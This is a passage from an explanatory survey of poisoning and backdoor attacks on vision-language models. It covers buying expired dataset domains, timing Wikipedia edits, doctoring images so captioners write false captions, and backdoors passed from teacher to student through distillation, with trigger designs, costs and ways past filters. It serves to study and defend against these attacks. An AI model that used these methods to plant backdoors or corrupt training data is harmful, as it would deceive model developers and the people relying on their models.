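Carlini and colleagues searched for domains that had changed hands and whose pictures had changed. For CC3M, they had the original files to compare. Among domains with more than ten pictures, they found one match, which belonged to a domain speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. A stricter comparison found two more domains, but both still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and re-encoded the pictures.

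The search of LAION-400M also found no attack, but it was much less thorough. Some 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022, on 4.2 million domains, and the team could inspect only a few thousand of those. A careful attacker who had bought a handful of small domains could easily have escaped notice. The lack of evidence is therefore some reason to think that CC3M was not attacked, but little reason to think the same of LAION-400M.

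Outsiders have put material into a training source by the simpler method of publishing a lot of it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) traced articles from Pravda, a pro-Russian propaganda network, in Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that many datasets start from. By November 2025 the archive held roughly 40,000 pieces from the network's English-language site. These are text, not images, and a very small share of the archive's billions of pages, but they show that an outsider with no special access can get material into the archive in bulk.

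The same method could in principle work for pictures, because the makers of image datasets extract image addresses and alternative text from Common Crawl. An attacker who publishes new pages controls both the picture and the caption, while one who buys a domain already on a dataset's list is sure of a place there but is stuck with someone else's caption. However, a maintainer may not use the new pages, and every quality filter will run on the poisoned pictures themselves.

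### Editing Wikipedia just before the snapshot

An attacker can poison some sources without buying anything. Anyone can edit Wikipedia, and developers train on complete copies of it, which Wikipedia published twice a month at the time of the study. Volunteers usually undo vandalism within minutes, so an edit made at a random moment would rarely end up in a dataset. In a *frontrunning* attack, someone makes a false edit shortly before the copying software reaches the article, so the copy keeps the edit even if a volunteer undoes it an hour later.

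Carlini and colleagues found that the software went through articles in a fixed order and at a steady pace, so they could usually predict to within about half an hour when it would reach a given article. From these predictions and 18 months of records on how quickly volunteers undid edits, they estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The team made no edits, and its estimates leave out bans and limits on how fast one person can edit, which would stop anyone from trying this on millions of articles.

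They suggested copying articles in random order, or holding each copy back for a day to allow time for corrections. They estimated that a one-day wait would have caught 90% of the edits that volunteers later undid, compared with 50% for a five-minute wait. The work concerns text, so it applies to VLMs mainly through their language models, though some image datasets also take pictures from Wikipedia articles.

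### A fingerprint for every picture

Split-view poisoning has a complete technical remedy. The maintainer computes a *cryptographic hash* of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and publishes it with the address. If x is the original file, x′ is the file that arrives later and H is the hash function, the downloader keeps the picture only when

H(x′) = H(x)

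An attacker can't make a different picture with the same hash. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of ten datasets, six of the datasets added hashes. The researchers also added a checking option to the most popular download program. FaceScrub and a later version of PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, only one checked them.

Requiring each picture to match the original file would discard many harmless pictures, because websites compress pictures again, resize them or upload sharper versions. Of the 3.3 million pictures in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the files from 2018. A developer who required a match would have discarded 62% of the pictures still available, nearly all of them harmless. COYO-700M instead published *perceptual hashes*, which stay the same when a picture changes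 slightly. Checking against these discards fewer pictures, but an attacker can design a picture to match a perceptual hash.

*RefinedGAW* (2026), a dataset drawn from German university websites, reports a similar loss in a more recent test on documents. An attempt to fetch a sample of its sources again in August 2026 recovered 40% of the PDF files, and 56% of those were identical to the archived copies. An exact check would have rejected the other 44% of the recovered files, and servers are probably less likely to recompress PDFs than web images.

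Unsurprisingly, then, developers leave the check off. *img2dataset*, the program behind about three quarters of the traffic that Carlini and colleagues recorded, computes a hash for each image by default but doesn't compare it with a published one unless the user asks. Its documentation recommends the comparison to anyone who wants "to be extra safe" and warns that it rejects some good images. When reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing, Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked it. They added that LAION had made its hashes optional because many people prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

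Maintainers can avoid this problem by storing the images instead of only linking to them. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) did so for about twelve million images, partly because other people can change what is at a web address. This was possible because the images were understood to be in the public domain. LAION does not have that freedom. When LAION-5B returned in 2024 after researchers had found child abuse material in it, 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being ‘Cleaned’ of Child Sexual Abuse* (2024) reported that thousands of links had been removed. Removing links does not stop people from changing the images at the remaining ones.

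### The lists are still in use

CommonPool, a 2023 list of 12.8 billion pictures, descends from the lists in the table and works the same way. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) put its downloads at more than two million by July 2025 and noted the risk of poisoning. They could still fetch 9.8 million of the 12.8 million pictures in its smallest version. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) found that 21.4% of the addresses in the same version failed in April 2025, all of which had worked two years before. DataComp, a related collection, is also still in use. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) recaptioned about 325.5 million of its pictures for training image generators.

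The failure rates don't measure how much of a dataset an attacker could buy. Broken or dead links made up only 35.4% of the failures in April 2025, and many of those may be missing pages on websites that still have an owner. In some other failures, the website refused access. Large hosts also supply much of the data. Lee and colleagues found that about 45% of the English-language pictures came from 50 domains, including Pinterest's, which is unlikely to expire. No one appears to have repeated the search for buyable domains since 2023, so the current price of 0.01% of a dataset is unknown.

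### Which instruction sets fetch live pictures?

Developers mostly use web-scale image lists for encoders and early training. LLaVA's first training stage, for instance, used pictures from CC3M. The claims company is more likely to download an instruction dataset, which is small enough for its publisher to supply the pictures as files. Not all publishers do so, and practice sometimes differs within the same family of datasets.

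The research institute Ai2 published PixMo in 2024 together with Molmo, a family of open VLMs. Parts of PixMo contain the web addresses of images instead of the image files. Oumi, an open-source library for training models, has a loader for PixMo's captions that passes each address to the training software. Oumi warns that some addresses return a "not found" error, both for the captions and for PixMo's questions and answers. On the page for Ai2's *pixmo-points*, a dataset that teaches models to point at objects, a user has reported that some image sources are no longer accessible.

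For a later set, *Molmo2 Multi-Image Pointing*, with 472,943 training examples, Ai2 still lists addresses but gives a hash for every picture. For another, *Molmo2-ER · CLEVR v1.0 (Stanford)*, which consists of questions about computer-drawn shapes, Ai2 supplies unmodified copies of the original files. To get around dead links, people can also use *mm-olmo-images*, an unofficial static copy of training pictures from several datasets, including PixMo, uploaded by the Hugging Face user royguw. They then depend on royguw instead of hundreds of small websites.

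| Set | How the pictures arrive | Who could swap one after publication |
|---|---|---|
| PixMo captions, questions and answers | From live addresses | Whoever controls the address |
| *Molmo2 Multi-Image Pointing* | From live addresses, with hashes | Nobody, if the user checks the hashes |
| *Molmo2-ER · CLEVR v1.0 (Stanford)* | As files from Ai2 | Ai2, or an intruder in its account |
| *mm-olmo-images* | As files from a third party | royguw, or an intruder in that account |

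Researchers also build new training sets from old lists of image links. *Theia* (2026) set a target of 100,000 images from Incidents1M, which supplies only labels and web addresses, and downloaded them from the original websites before adding captions. The software replaced each permanently failed link with another from the remaining 1.7 million. It also checked that each file had arrived complete, which catches broken files and error pages but not an intact image that an attacker might substitute.

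An instruction set with live addresses is thus open to the same attack as LAION-400M. It offers an attacker far less to buy, though. Carlini and colleagues could find 1,000 captions that mentioned apples on cheap domains because they had 408 million pictures to search. At the same density, a set of 500,000 would contain

1,000 × 500,000 / 408,000,000 ≈ 1.2

such captions. One apple is well short of the fifty or so examples that the attacks on fine-tuning needed, and cracked violins are rarer than apples. The density in a particular set could be higher, if for example its makers had taken many pictures of one subject from a single small shop that later closed. Checking for such a case would take far fewer lookups than Carlini and colleagues needed for LAION, yet no count for PixMo seems to have been published.

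Split-view poisoning therefore looks affordable for an attacker but hard to target at a company that fine-tunes on public instruction data. It better suits someone who wants to influence widely used encoders and can wait.

### Owners who poison their own pictures

Some people alter pictures on websites they legitimately own. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool for artists whose work ends up in training data against their wishes. The tool changes a picture of a car, for example, so that a person still sees a car but an image generator trained on it learns features of a cow. After training on enough of these pictures captioned "car", the generator draws cows when someone asks for cars. Fifty altered pictures were likely to be enough to do this to SDXL, a leading open generator of the time. The tool is meant to deter developers from ignoring artists' requests not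 to use their work, since doing so would risk damaging the model.

Fifty altered pictures is surprisingly few, given how many unaltered pictures of cars a generator's training data contains. Shan and colleagues give two reasons why so few can work. First, a single concept makes up a small part of even a huge dataset. In a LAION collection of 600 million pictures, 92% of the nouns they checked each appeared in fewer than 0.04% of the captions. Second, unaltered pictures vary so much in composition and caption wording that their effects partly cancel out, whereas the altered ones all push the model in the same direction. If this holds for VLMs too, unaltered examples protect a model less than their number suggests.

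It is doubtful that Nightshade's own pictures affect VLMs. The tool computes its changes with an open image generator, and generators use a different kind of image encoder from the CLIP-like ones in most VLMs. Xu and colleagues found that their poison weakened even between one VLM and another. Nightshade's method otherwise resembles Shadowcast's, so adapting it to VLM encoders would not require a large change. There seems to be no public count of the online pictures that carry Nightshade's changes. Download numbers wouldn't provide one, because one artist may treat a single drawing and another a whole portfolio.

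*DP2-VL* (Miao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool to stop a stranger from collecting someone's photographs from social media and fine-tuning a VLM to name that person and their friends, family or car. The owner alters the photographs before posting them. The tool searches for faint pixel changes that push the features produced by the VLM's encoder and connector away from their original values, z, and towards −z. A model fine-tuned on the altered photographs associates the person's name with that other region of the feature space. A new, unaltered photograph of the same person falls outside that region, so the model fails to recognise the face.

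Miao and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 with a LoRA adapter on photographs of ten people, then asked it about new photographs of them. The model gave the right identity in 94% of tests when none of the training photographs were protected and in 2% when all of them were. Protecting a fifth of them lowered the 94% figure only to 85%, and protecting four fifths lowered it to 51%, so someone who finds a few old, unprotected photographs can undo much of the benefit.

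Ordinary processing also weakened the protection. When the stranger heavily compressed fully protected photographs before training, the model named the person in 24% of tests, and cleaning them with an image generator raised this to 28%. The tool worked about as well on Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but Miao and colleagues computed the changes for each model separately, and an owner who posts a photograph doesn't know which model a stranger will use.

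The experiment confirms that altered pictures alone, with no control over the text, can disrupt the fine-tuning of a VLM. The model failed to learn something, which is easier to cause than a chosen false answer, and the effect was strong only when nearly all the pictures of a subject came from the same source. The claims company's archive of kettles comes from thousands of customers, so a few who alter their photographs this way would make little difference. A shop that supplied every picture of a violin could do more damage.

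## Can a doctored image make the annotating model write a false caption?

Carlini and colleagues described an attacker who buys a domain and so controls the pictures it hosts, but not their captions. If the dataset's builder has a model write new captions, the attacker can't rely on the old ones either. But the new captions depend on the pictures, so by altering a picture to make the annotating model misread it, the attacker can get the model to write a false caption that the attacker had no way to supply directly.

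### Who writes the text

A doctored image couldn't have caused false captions in the original LLaVA data, because Liu and colleagues used a text-only GPT-4 that never received the pictures. *To See is to Believe* (2023) argued that writing answers from text descriptions limits a model's understanding of visual detail, and replaced the text-only annotator with GPT-4V, which takes the picture as input.

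Other builders did the same on a larger scale. ShareGPT4V started with 100,000 captions from GPT-4V, and a captioning model trained on those wrote 1.2 million. *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs* (2026) still trains on the set, and lists among its image sources 14,000 web-crawled pairs, 6,000 web pictures of landmarks and 3,000 of celebrities. *VisionFoundry* (2026) reports that ALLaVA, another model-written set, has 3.4 million captions and question-answer pairs. For *ModernVBERT* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash captioned about 333,000 pictures. The largest example, from *HQ-CLIP* (2025), is used to train vision encoders and has 1.4 billion samples, too many for anyone to read.

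### A statue that the captioner calls a cat

Doctored pictures have misled captioning models for almost a decade. *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples* (2017) made a model write a chosen caption, or include chosen keywords, by changing images too slightly for a person to notice. In *CaptionFool*, Parekh (2026) altered 7 of the 577 patches that a captioning model divides an image into. The model then wrote the target caption 94–96% of the time, and the same alteration worked on any picture. If this attack also works on the models that annotate training data, an outsider could plant whole sentences in the captions, including the refusals and slogans that backdoors need.

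Those attacks stop once the model writes a false caption. In June 2025, researchers used such captions to poison another model's training data, an attack they called *adversarial mislabelling*. As in Shadowcast, they alter a photograph of, for example, a statue so that its features resemble those of a cat photograph. A person still sees a statue, but the captioner describes a cat, and the builder adds the image and its false caption to the training set.

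The attack was tested on three open VLMs used as captioners: LLaVA, BLIP-3 and CogVLM. It worked 72% of the time on average on pictures from LAION, and 91% on a collection of more detailed photographs. To count as a success, a caption had to mention the cat, leave out the statue, and match the cat photograph better than the statue photograph. Rewording the caption request made hardly any difference.

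The team then poisoned image generators, not VLMs. It fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs and measured how often the generator failed to draw the concept a user asked for.

| Mislabelled pictures per concept | Generator fails to draw the concept |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 125 | 95% |

The 125 pictures for each concept are 1% of the training set, but the team attacked 25 concepts at once, so a quarter of all the pairs were false. In a second test, a generator trained from scratch on about 500,000 pairs failed 97% of the time when each concept had 500 mislabelled pictures, or 0.1% of the set.

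Both tests favour the attacker. Every mislabelled picture in them had already misled the captioner, whereas some of a real attacker's pictures would fail to. It is also easier to stop a generator from drawing a cat than to make it draw a statue, although the generators often did draw one. The damage may also fade with further training. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned the fine-tuning of a newer generator and then trained it on clean human preferences about the same kind of request, which gradually weakened the poison.

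### Commercial captioners

An attacker can't inspect the encoder inside a paid service, and pictures altered to mislead one captioner misled a different one less than 1% of the time. The mislabelling team therefore computed the changes against eight public encoders at once. The new pictures misled Microsoft's Azure captioner 42% of the time and Google's Vertex captioner 45% of the time. Generators fine-tuned on the resulting image-caption pairs failed to draw the concept 82% of the time with Microsoft's captions and 73% of the time with Google's.

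At those rates, an attacker needs about 300 altered pictures to get 125 false captions. The attacker can first buy captions from the same service, which is open to anyone, and then post only the pictures that it misreads. Microsoft charged $0.60 per thousand captions and Google $1.50, so screening the pictures with five tries each would cost a dollar or two. The team reported the problem to both companies, and Microsoft replied that it saw no security impact. Both services may well behave differently now.

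The team also planned a version of the tool for artists who want to deter unauthorised training. A dataset builder could therefore encounter such images even if no criminal is involved, as with Nightshade.

### Would a VLM learn the falsehood?

An attack that works on an image generator may not work on a VLM. A generator represents images differently from the annotator, so the altered statue is still represented as a statue, and training on it with the caption "cat" teaches the generator that cats look like statues. A VLM often has an encoder much like the annotator's. If the alteration makes both encoders produce the features of a cat, the new VLM is trained to associate those features with the word "cat" and learns nothing false.

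The same reasoning applies to Shadowcast. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a low-fuel light so that some encoders produce the features of a check-engine light, and a builder then uses an annotating model to recaption it. What the new model learns depends on which of the two models, the annotating model or the new one, misidentifies the light.

| Annotator takes it for | New model's encoder takes it for | What the pair teaches |
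|---|---|---|
| Fuel light | Fuel light | Nothing false |
| Fuel light | Engine light | Engine lights mean low fuel (Shadowcast) |
| Engine light | Fuel light | Fuel lights are engine lights (adversarial mislabelling) |
| Engine light | Engine light | Nothing false |

Both attacks therefore require the two encoders to represent the doctored image differently. Recaptioning would probably undo Shadowcast if the annotator shared an encoder with the model in training, but an annotator with a very different encoder might write "low fuel light", which is the text that Shadowcast requires. Recaptioning would weaken the persuasive versions of the attack in either case, because it removes the sentences about vitamins and exercise that the attacker added.

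The Shadowcast experiments don't test this argument, because Xu and colleagues had the captions written from the original pictures before altering them. There seems to be no published experiment that recaptions the altered pictures and trains a model on the result.

The nearest evidence is a comparison of poison filters in *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026). One filter, which asks a VLM whether a picture and its text agree, flagged 14% of Shadowcast's pairs and 23% of the clean ones, so the VLM evidently still matched most of the altered pictures to their text. A captioner of the same kind would presumably describe them correctly and leave the poison intact. But agreeing with a text is easier than writing one unprompted, so a VLM that accepts a correct caption might still write a false one. Another of the paper's measures gives some reason to expect false captions. It uses a public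 CLIP encoder to check whether a picture's nearest neighbours in the dataset and its text's nearest neighbours lead to the same examples. With a threshold that would flag 5% of clean pairs, it caught 90% of the poison, so that encoder, at least, seems to have placed many of the altered pictures among pictures of something else.

Adversarial mislabelling requires the captioning model's encoder and the new model's encoder to disagree about a picture, which may be common. Pictures computed against eight encoders misled LLaVA 73% of the time but CogVLM only 19%. If both models were tested on the same pictures, at least 54% of the pictures misled LLaVA but not CogVLM. Training CogVLM on LLaVA's captions for those pictures would therefore expose it to many false pairs. However, the more encoders an alteration misleads, the more likely it is to mislead the new model's encoder as well, in which case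 it does no harm. This is a problem for an attacker who targets an unknown commercial captioner.

The order in which a builder captions and compresses the pictures also matters. If the builder captions the original files and then compresses them, compression may remove the alteration and leave an ordinary statue with a caption about a cat. The mislabelling team tested a defence that compresses a copy for the captioner and pairs the caption with the original file. This would not protect a VLM builder against Shadowcast, because the captioner would describe the picture correctly and the new model would train on the altered version. Captioning and training on the same compressed file avoids both problems, provided that compression removes the alteration.

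None of this protects an encoder trained from scratch, because it has not yet learned to interpret the altured image. In this respect it is more like the image generator. *HQ-CLIP* trains its encoders from scratch on model-written descriptions, then uses one of them in LLaVA-1.5. A false caption could therefore affect a VLM through its encoder, even if it would have had no effect in fine-tuning.

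### Words inside the picture

An outsider could also write an instruction on the picture, such as a note in the corner to describe a cracked suitcase as undamaged. This takes no computation and no knowledge of anyone's encoder. It leaves the suitcase unaltered, so the new model would receive the features of a cracked suitcase with a false description, as the attacker wants. But the note is also in the image, so the new model may learn to associate the false description with the note instead of the crack.

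Most research on instructions inside images concerns deployed models. *Repeat-After-Me* (2026) develops such images and tests several defences against them. One defence tells the model to treat any text in the image as data. Another uses a separate model to extract the text and remove anything that looks like an instruction. A dataset builder could use either, but the paper did not test them against an attacker who had prepared for them.

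*Vis-Poison* (2026) comes closer to captioning, though its target is a system that looks up pictures to answer questions. GPT-5.4 captioned 180 doctored pictures. A forensic tool for detecting edited images blocked only 4% of the pictures, and a text checker blocked 23% of the captions. The same checker blocked every sample from an older attack that relies on written instructions. If builders run this kind of text check, an attacker would do better with a picture that misinforms the captioner than with written instructions.

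Some annotating models receive text along with the picture, which gives an attacker a simpler way to influence the caption. The *ModernVBERT* captions drew on the metadata of existing image-classification datasets, which should help when a picture is misleading, as long as the attacker didn't write the metadata. The Qwen team's captioner, however, also received the text that came with each web image. The website's owner may have written that text, and could then have some influence over the new caption without altering the image.

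### What a builder's filters would catch

The mislabelling team tested four filters on its image-caption pairs, each set to discard 5% of clean data. Filtering by image quality removed 6% of the poisoned pairs, and filtering by caption quality removed 1%, because a misled captioner's output is still fluent. Discarding pairs that were hard for the generator to learn removed 45%. Filtering by how well the image and caption matched, as measured by CLIP, removed all of them.

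That last result didn't hold up when the team designed the pictures to score well with CLIP. The same filter then removed only 6% of them. It removed 13% of the pictures made for unknown captioners, which the team had not designed to pass it. JPEG compression stopped the basic attack completely, but pictures designed to survive compression misled the captioner 89% of the time.

Whether using several captioners helped depended on how the builder chose among their captions. With three captioners and a largely random choice, the pictures designed to evade defences produced a false caption 38% of the time. When the builder always kept the caption that CLIP rated best, the figure was 99%, because the pictures had been made to score well with CLIP. Redrawing every picture with an image generator was the only defence that held up, cutting false captions to 1.7%. But it also blurred the unaltered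 pictures so much that a builder applying the usual quality threshold would throw away over a quarter of the set, and redrawing 50,000 pictures took more than 26 days on one graphics card.

*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into an instruction set of 24 million samples and used Qwen models to score every question and answer on formatting, relevance, whether the question needs the picture, and whether the question suits the picture. None of these scores directly measures whether the answer is true, so "the suitcase is undamaged" could score well beside a photograph of a cracked one. Human reviewers did check samples, but mainly to confirm that the conversion had kept the original annotations. The team also got better models by keeping a broad mixture than by filtering hard on the scores, which gives other builders of instruction sets little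 reason to filter more.

A second check by a different VLM is practical. *ROVI* (2025), a set of about a million recaptioned pictures for training image generators, used one VLM to describe each picture and another to check the objects that detection software then found. The checking took 450 of the project's 1,960 hours of GPU time, about 1.6 seconds per picture. An attacker would have to mislead both models, which is harder if their encoders differ. However, the VLM check in *TraceGuard* also rejected nearly a quarter of the clean pairs in the Shadowcast test.

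The claims company is safe from this route as long as staff write the decisions on its old claims. If it has a VLM describe the archive to save money, each claimant's photograph also influences its own caption. A claimant would still need the captioner to miss a crack that the company's own model detects. The mislabelling experiments used cats and statues, and nobody appears to have tried hairline cracks, which a captioner might miss even in an unaltered photograph.

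## Does a backdoored teacher pass its backdoor to the model it trains?

In the mislabelling experiments, the captioning models worked normally except when doctored pictures misled them. An annotating model can also be the source of the poison if someone planted a backdoor in it before the developer obtained it, even if the developer's own pictures and questions are clean.

*Distillation* means training one model, the *student*, on the output of another, the *teacher*. If a large VLM assesses damage well but costs too much to run on every claim, the claims company might train a small model to imitate it. If the teacher has a hidden rule that a green sticker means "pay in full", the student may learn that rule too. This depends mostly on whether the student learns from the teacher's written answers or from the probabilities it used to generate them.

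### Why written answers usually come out clean

In *sequence distillation*, the student trains on the teacher's answers to the developer's questions. A backdoored teacher answers ordinary questions normally, so if none of the questions contains the trigger, the planted behaviour shouldn't appear in the answers.

Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, measured this protection in language models. They fine-tuned a Llama teacher on poisoned data, had it answer questions from public instruction sets, and counted the answers that contained the poison. They report that fewer than 0.1% did, even with much more poison in the teacher's training data. Their detailed results include a few higher figures, up to 0.45% for a standard backdoor and 1.1% for a planted mathematical falsehood.

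They also searched 4.3 million questions from three public datasets for the subjects of the poison, such as Donald Trump for a model trained to praise him. At most 0.24% of the questions in any dataset touched on such a subject. An attacker therefore gains little by poisoning the teacher more heavily, because the developer chooses the questions.

In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found the same with a backdoor that makes a model refuse requests. Their teachers refused at least 98.5% of prompts that contained the trigger. Students trained on the teachers' written output refused 1.7% of these prompts on average, slightly less than the 2.2% they had refused before distillation.

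Other properties did pass from teacher to student. When the researchers fine-tuned teachers on questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, the students' average score on the test rose from 26% to 31%, although the students had trained only on the teachers' answers to unrelated questions. Mansurov and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a test changes a teacher's output broadly, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger is present. They ran most experiments only once, so small differences mean little, but the gap between 98.5% and 1.7% is large.

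A visual trigger should be even harder to pass on by accident, because few photographs of kettles include a round green sticker. An attacker could choose a more common object as the trigger, but the teacher would then write false answers about many of the developer's pictures, and someone might notice.

### Poison inside ordinary answers

To get around this protection, Liang and colleagues inserted the poisoned text into existing answers on other subjects instead of adding separate poisoned examples to the teacher's training data. They placed it after common phrases that could continue in many ways, where a model does not strongly predict any particular next word, and added connecting text to make the insertion read more naturally. A teacher trained this way tends to include the poisoned text in its answers whatever the question is about. They call this a virus infection attack because a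 computer virus similarly attaches itself to a harmless program.

With 2% of the teacher's training examples altered, the method raised the share of answers containing the poison from under 0.5% to between 22% and 67% for five kinds of backdoor. For slanted opinions and recommendations, the method's most effective version raised the share above 85%. Student models trained on these answers showed the backdoor behavior about as often as the poisoned teachers did.

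The method made the teacher's backdoor less reliable. One backdoor had made the teacher refuse every triggered request, but it worked only 58% of the time afterwards. Using half the poison in the old way and half in the new restored the success rate to 100%, and 79% of the answers then contained the poison. Liang and colleagues warn that this mixture doesn't guarantee a high success rate in the student.

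A developer who reads a page of such a teacher's output before training on it would very probably notice the inserted passages. To spread a backdoor, each passage has to describe a triggered request and the response the attacker wants, and it appears in answers unrelated to either. If half of the answers contain such a passage, the chance that ten random ones are all clean is about one in a thousand. Liang and colleagues tested an automatic detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable the text is, but they applied it to the teacher's training examples rather than its answers. It caught 87% of passages inserted at random places and about 30% of those placed carefully and given connecting text, while wrongly flagging 14% of clean examples.

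All of these tests used text-only models. A VLM teacher could presumably spread a trigger phrase or a false claim about a brand of suitcase in the same way. It couldn't put a visual trigger into the student's training data, because it writes only the answers and the developer supplies the pictures. The claims company would be safer still if the teacher filled in the company's short form, which has no room for an extra paragraph.

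### What the probabilities give away

A written answer records one word at each position, but the teacher also computed a probability for every word it could have written there. A student can train to match all these probabilities, which gives it more information per example. If the trigger raises the probability of "sorry" from one in a million to one in a hundred, the written answer will almost always look the same, but a student trained on the probabilities still learns from the change.

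Training a student to match a backdoored teacher's probabilities doesn't pass on most existing backdoors. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) took six backdoored language models and trained students to match their probabilities on a popular set of clean instructions. All six backdoors made the teacher comply with harmful requests, in one case 93% of the time, but no student complied with more than 6% of triggered requests. The triggers were rare words or phrases, chosen so that nobody would set them off by accident, so they hardly ever appeared in the instructions.

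De Muri and colleagues then built a trigger from several words that are each common but rarely appear together, so the teacher's answers usually look normal. Each word alone shifts the teacher's probabilities slightly towards the planted behaviour, and over thousands of examples the student learns to connect the words with that behaviour. The attack succeeded in up to about 60% of tests on students, although students of a clean teacher also complied with about 10% of the same harmful requests. The attacker has to guess which public dataset the developer will use, but some backdoors transferred strongly even when the guess was wrong.

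Mansurov and colleagues compared the two distillation methods using a trigger of this kind and the same 3,000 questions. A Gemma student trained on written answers refused 1.5% of triggered prompts, while one trained to match the teacher's probabilities refused 85.5%. For Qwen students, the figures were 3% and 69%.

They also tested a nonsense word and two random numbers, which should be useless as triggers according to De Muri and colleagues' explanation. These still worked in 42% to 46% of tests on the Gemma student, but much less often on the Qwen students. Common words evidently help a backdoor transfer, but in some models it can transfer without them. Refusing may also be easier to pass on than complying with harmful requests.

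The students rarely refused in the teacher's exact words. None of their answers contained the sentence the attacker had planted, even in the tests where 85.5% of answers were refusals.

### The student writes and the teacher scores

A newer method, *on-policy distillation*, seems safer than either. The student writes its own answers, and the teacher only scores them:

1. The student receives a picture and a question, and writes an answer.
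2. The teacher receives the same picture and question, along with the student's answer. At each position, it computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

The teacher never writes anything, so there is no false answer for the student to copy. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, tested whether this protects VLMs. The training minimises

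E_c [ D_KL( π_s(· | c) ‖ π_T(· | c) ) ]

where

D_KL( π_s ‖ π_T ) = Σ_w π_s(w | c) · log [ π_s(w | c) / π_T(w | c) ]

Here c is the context, meaning the picture, the question and the part of the answer the student has written so far. π_s(w | c) and π_T(w | c) are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to token w in that context. E_c is the average over contexts from the student's own answers. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

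This version is called the reverse divergence because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas standard distillation weights by the teacher's. Training does little to raise the probability of a token that the student almost never uses, even when the teacher strongly favours it. A student that never refuses to describe a photograph should therefore learn to refuse slowly.

### Nothing at 5%, almost everything at 10%

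In the main experiments, the attacker supplies the backdoored teacher and adds some triggered pictures, without answers, to the student's training data. The trigger is a faint textured patch in one corner that partly takes on the colour of its surroundings, and the planted behaviour is refusing to describe the picture. The researchers used three families of VLM and a public set of 6,000 captioned photographs, and kept the vision encoders frozen.

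The table gives the share of triggered test pictures that the student refused to describe. Arrows point from teacher to student, and sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Teacher → student | Highest share of triggered training pictures with no effect | Refusals at the next share tested | Refusals at the share after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 7 → 7 | 5% | 3.9% (at 7.5%) | 99.1% (at 10%) |
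| LLaVA-1.5, 13 → 7 | 10% | 99.4% (at 12.5%) | 99.8% (at 15%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 → 7 | 5% | 66.5% (at 7.5%) | 99.7% (at 10%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 → 3 | 7.5% | 72.8% (at 10%) | 98.6% (at 12.5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8 → 8 | 0% | 34.7% (at 2.5%) | 97.5% (at 5%) |
| InternVL2.5, 8 → 2 | 2.5% | 72.0% (at 5%) | 85.0% (at 7.5%) |

Each figure is an average of three runs, so the change is more abrupt than the figures suggest. The spread behind the 66.5% shows that the backdoor took hold almost completely in two runs and not at all in the third. On pictures without the trigger, the students refused less than 2% of the time, and their captions were about as good as before.

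These thresholds apply to a particular point in training, 400 steps for most pairs, and generally fall as training continues, so they are not safe doses. With 10% triggered pictures, the backdoor in the smaller Qwen student had no effect for the first 350 steps, but it worked in 74% of tests at step 400 and in 98% at step 800. A developer who tested the student at step 300 would not have found the backdoor, even with the right trigger.

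Fu and colleagues explain the delay with a formula for how strongly a training step pushes the student towards refusing. In the simple case where student and teacher differ only in how often they refuse, the push is proportional to

p(1 − p) · (h − z)

where p is the student's probability of refusing, z is the same probability expressed as log-odds, log[p/(1 − p)], and h is the teacher's log-odds. Suppose the teacher refuses triggered pictures 99% of the time and the student starts at 0.1%. The push is then about 0.0115. By the time the student refuses half of them, it has grown to 1.15, a hundred times as much. So the backdoor spends most of the training barely moving and then spreads quickly.

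This also explains why a developer can't stop the attack by filtering out bad answers. When the researchers removed every refusal that the student wrote during training, the finished students still refused 78% to 99.7% of triggered pictures. The teacher's probabilities at the start of an otherwise normal caption were enough to pass on the backdoor. The same filter greatly weakened the attack when the student trained on the teacher's answers instead of its own.

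The attack also doesn't depend on the student writing new answers as it learns. When trained on a fixed set of its early answers, the smaller Qwen student took longer to acquire the backdoor but ended at the same level, 98.9% after 800 steps. A test with a Qwen teacher and an InternVL student, which have different vision encoders, showed a similar sudden rise, so a private encoder may not protect a developer here as it did against Shadowcast.

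The main obstacle is the number of triggered pictures the attacker needs. At 16 examples per step, 10% over 400 steps is 640 pictures, far more than the fifty or so examples that some other attacks needed. However, the attacker doesn't have to supply any text with them. A claimant controls only the photograph and so couldn't carry out the earlier attacks, but a claimant working with whoever published the teacher could supply triggered photographs and let the teacher write the answers. In an archive of 4,000 claims, they would have to file about 400, which is hard to justify for a payout as small as the price of a kettle.

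### When the attacker controls only the teacher

The attack is harder when the developer's pictures are all clean. In this case, ordinary teachers did not pass on a backdoor for any pair in the table. Fu and colleagues got a teacher to pass one on by changing it in two ways.

First, they trained the teacher to keep describing triggered pictures normally while giving refusal words a higher probability than usual, though still well under half. Second, they replaced the corner patch with a faint random texture over the whole picture. They reason that some of the fine texture in natural photographs, such as grass, fabric or gravel, slightly resembles this trigger. If so, clean photographs raise the teacher's refusal probability a little, and the student learns from many such small increases.

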